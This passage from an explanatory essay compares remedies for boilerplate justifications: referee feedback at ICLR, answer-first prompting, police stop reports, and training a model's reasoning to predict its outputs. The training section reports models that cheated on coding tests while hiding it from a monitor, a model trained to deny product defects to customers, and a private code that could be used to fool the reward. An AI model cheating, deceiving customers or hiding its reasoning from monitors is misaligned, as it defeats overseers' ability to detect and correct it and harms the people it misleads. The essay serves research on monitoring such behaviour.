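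Other model-run tests then blocked suggestions that merely praised the referee, repeated the referee's point, addressed the paper's authors or had the wrong format. If a set of suggestions failed, the software made one more attempt. Feedback went to 18,946 reviews. The software classified 2,692 others as not needing any, and its suggestions for another 829 failed the tests. The abstract's figure of more than 20,000 therefore fits the number of reviews selected, not the number that received feedback.

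| Outcome | Controls | Selected for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Referees who revised their review | 9.4% | 26.6% of those who received feedback |
| Average words added to the review | 7 | 21 |
| Average length of authors' replies (words) | 807 | 855 |
| Average length of referees' answers to them (words) | 110 | 116 |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The feedback clearly led more referees to revise. Even if nobody had revised the selected reviews that got no feedback, the rate for all selected reviews would have been 22%. The feedback had a small effect on length, adding 14 words per review. Thakkar and colleagues also report that referees who revised after feedback added 80 words on average, but only the 14 words can be credited to the feedback, because those referees chose to revise and people who submitted early were more likely to do so.

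Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The reviews came only from referees who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them, so the result doesn't describe the average review. Thakkar and colleagues also cite a study in which the length of peer reviews strongly biased people's judgments of them.

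The feedback had no significant effect on average scores or on acceptance. Given the number of papers, the acceptance figures are compatible with anything from almost no effect to an increase of about three percentage points.

The trial did not directly measure whether comments came to depend more on the paper, and its examples are mixed. One referee asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The software replied that the paper had results for Llama 2, and the referee asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead. That question depends on what the paper had already tested. Another referee, who had complained that a paper covered too few visual tasks, pasted in two questions the software suggested. One asked what "unique challenges" would arise in other areas, which a referee could ask about almost any paper. Thakkar and colleagues present both as successful revisions. Swapping the revised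 comments among papers, as Liang and colleagues did with GPT-4's reviews, would show which kind was more common.

### Asking for the answer first, then the evidence

Developers can give a model stricter instructions than a conference can give its referees. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, had four small open models answer yes-or-no questions from law, medicine and finance in four labeled parts:

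1. Commit to an answer.
2. List two or three specific facts from the source.
3. Explain how each fact supports the answer.
4. Restate the answer and the main evidence.

The models got 83.9% of the questions right when they gave an answer and then listed facts to support it, compared with 80.9% when they gave only an answer and 78.6% when they reasoned step by step first. A reader can also look up the listed facts. But because the answer comes first, the model may have found the facts afterwards to defend it. Qian and colleagues accept this because they aim to improve how a model defends a conclusion, not how it reaches one.

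Part of the format's apparent benefit to accuracy may come from making answers easier for the scoring program to find. When Qian and colleagues dropped the instruction to cite specific facts, accuracy fell by 4.5 points. When they dropped the instructions to state the answer clearly and set it apart, accuracy fell by 32.9 points, to 51.0%, and to 35.1% on the financial questions. That is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, so the scoring program may often have failed to find an answer in the text.

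A program scores specificity by counting numbers, quotations, words such as "first" and "second", and headings such as "KEY FACTS". An explanation gets full marks if it has at least four of these and no more than one vague word, such as "generally". Another score counts evidence phrases, such as "based on" and "according to". The correlation with whether the answer was right was 0.36 for the specificity score and 0.23 for the evidence score.

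Suppose the bank rewarded its loan officers for high specificity scores. An officer could send every applicant this letter: "KEY FACTS: First, our lending policy has 14 sections. Second, section 4.2 requires 620 points." It would get full marks because it has a heading, two counting words and three numbers. "Your income is too low for the repayments" has none of these features and would get the lowest score, although Adams would learn something only from this second letter. Qian and colleagues concede that a response can score well and still contain factual errors, and they warn that a structured justification may make a wrong answer more convincing.

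### Checks that irrelevant detail won't pass

A matching test would catch the letter about the 14 sections because it is the same for everyone. For the police reports, the inspector would first remove the details of clothing, time and place, then ask a reader to match the rest to the videos. The two reports of a dense three-inch object would be very hard to tell apart.

An invented detail can pass a matching test, so someone also has to compare a sample of cases with the record. The sample can be small if the aim is only to find out whether a practice exists. If one report in ten gives a false ground, a random sample of 29 reports has a 95% chance of including at least one such report. The auditor should draw the sample from all decisions, including those without a written reason. In a June letter, the NYPD Monitor (2026) reported that officers had filed no report for 29% of the stops in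 an audit of the third quarter of 2025.

A detail can also be true but play no part in the decision, and an edit test can reveal this. If a letter gives Adams's income as the reason, the decision should change when the inspector raises that income enough. If she changes only the number of sections in the lending policy, the decision should stay the same, which would show that the number played no part in it.

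Counts of names, numbers and quotations can still help a reviewer choose which letters to read. But a high count is much weaker evidence of a good reason once officers' pay or a model's training depends on the count.

### Training a model's reasoning to predict its output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and two other researchers return to their reward for reasoning that helps to predict the output, which doesn't count surface features. For each prompt x, the model writes several pairs of reasoning z and output o. The reward for pair i is

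rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log (average of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all k)]

If the model writes the same stock sentence every time, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero.

Anwar and colleagues earlier combined this reward with rewards for doing the task and satisfying a monitor. The new method uses it without the other two, in a separate stage after ordinary training, so the model gets no feedback from a monitor that it could learn to fool. The researchers cap the reward so that the most informative quarter of attempts gain nothing by becoming more informative, which focuses training on the rest. They also limit how far the model's outputs can move from what the original model would produce after the same reasoning. Otherwise the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code in which harmless-looking sentences stand for particular outputs.

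One experiment started with a coding model that had learned to pass the visible tests by cheating while hiding this from a monitor. The table compares the full method with two alternatives.

| Model | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating caught by the monitor | False alarms | Average length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86% | 11% | 1% | 3% | 53 |
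| Full method | 27% | 49% | 37% | 4% | 237 |
| No limit on changes to outputs | 11% | 21% | 55% | 20% | 359 |
| Reward for longer reasoning only | 64% | 27% | 4% | 3% | 233 |

The model trained only to write more produced reasoning of about the same length as the model trained with the full method, but the monitor detected almost none of its cheating, so length explains little of the improvement in detection. The full method also reduced cheating, mainly because the model began to write reasoning that led to correct code. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained.

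Another model had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects to customers and to obscure its reasons. The training reduced its denials from 56% to 25% of the cases with a defect and raised the monitor's detection rate for denials from 40% to 93%. The method also helped with models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. On three sets of harmful requests, it raised one monitor's accuracy at predicting whether answers would be safe by 5 to 11 percentage points, even though the reasoning became slightly shorter.

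The gains require longer reasoning, which is a drawback when a developer wants it short. After the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to be brief, their method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. Simply rewarding longer reasoning was competitive with their method in this setting.

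Answers copied into the reasoning don't explain the gains either, since deleting them hardly changed the monitorability scores. The researchers have weaker evidence that the reasoning had more influence on the answer. They measured how often some stretch of reasoning changed the probability of the final answer. The rate rose in every comparison, but by at most eight percentage points, and the margins of error overlapped. They also say further work must establish whether the gains survive more training and deliberate attempts at evasion.

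### Comparing the remedies

Better forms and text help little if the reader has no reason to object. In the 2023 audit, New York's supervisors judged only 1% of stops unlawful, while the monitor's team judged 22% unlawful. Supervisors still approved 99% of stops in the first half of 2025, according to a February letter from the NYPD Monitor (2026).

The person stopped knows more about what happened and has a stronger motive to complain. Scheindlin's 2013 ruling recommended that any card given to that person state the reason for the stop, but in feedback sessions reported by the monitor, some people said officers had patted them down without giving one. Canada has moved in this direction by sending refused applicants the officer's notes.

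The table also includes two remedies from earlier sections: telling models to name every ground for a refusal, and training them only on prompts where rewards vary.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative police form | Form | Audits after the change, with no control group | Officers can reuse phrases that satisfy the law |
| Suggestions to referees | Feedback | Large randomized trial | Didn't measure dependence on the paper |
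| Answer first, then evidence | Form | The same questions under different prompts | Irrelevant details can raise the score |
| Naming every ground | Form | Comparisons checked against exact rules | Most small models also cited more unrelated facts |
| Sending applicants the officer's notes | Audience | No measured effect yet | Notes can be boilerplate too |
| Filtering prompts by reward variance | Training | Controlled training runs | Can discard useful data |
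| Rewarding informative reasoning | Training | Controlled runs, including controls for length | Untested against deliberate evasion |

The ICLR trial is the best evidence about human writers, but it tested a mild intervention and mostly measured revisions and length. The training experiments measured something closer to what an overseer needs, but only in open models and mostly on short tasks. The bank could combine the two approaches by choosing loan officers at random to receive feedback on their draft letters, then comparing the two groups' letters. It would do this by matching the letters to files and checking a sample of the stated grounds, rather than by counting the numbers in each letter.
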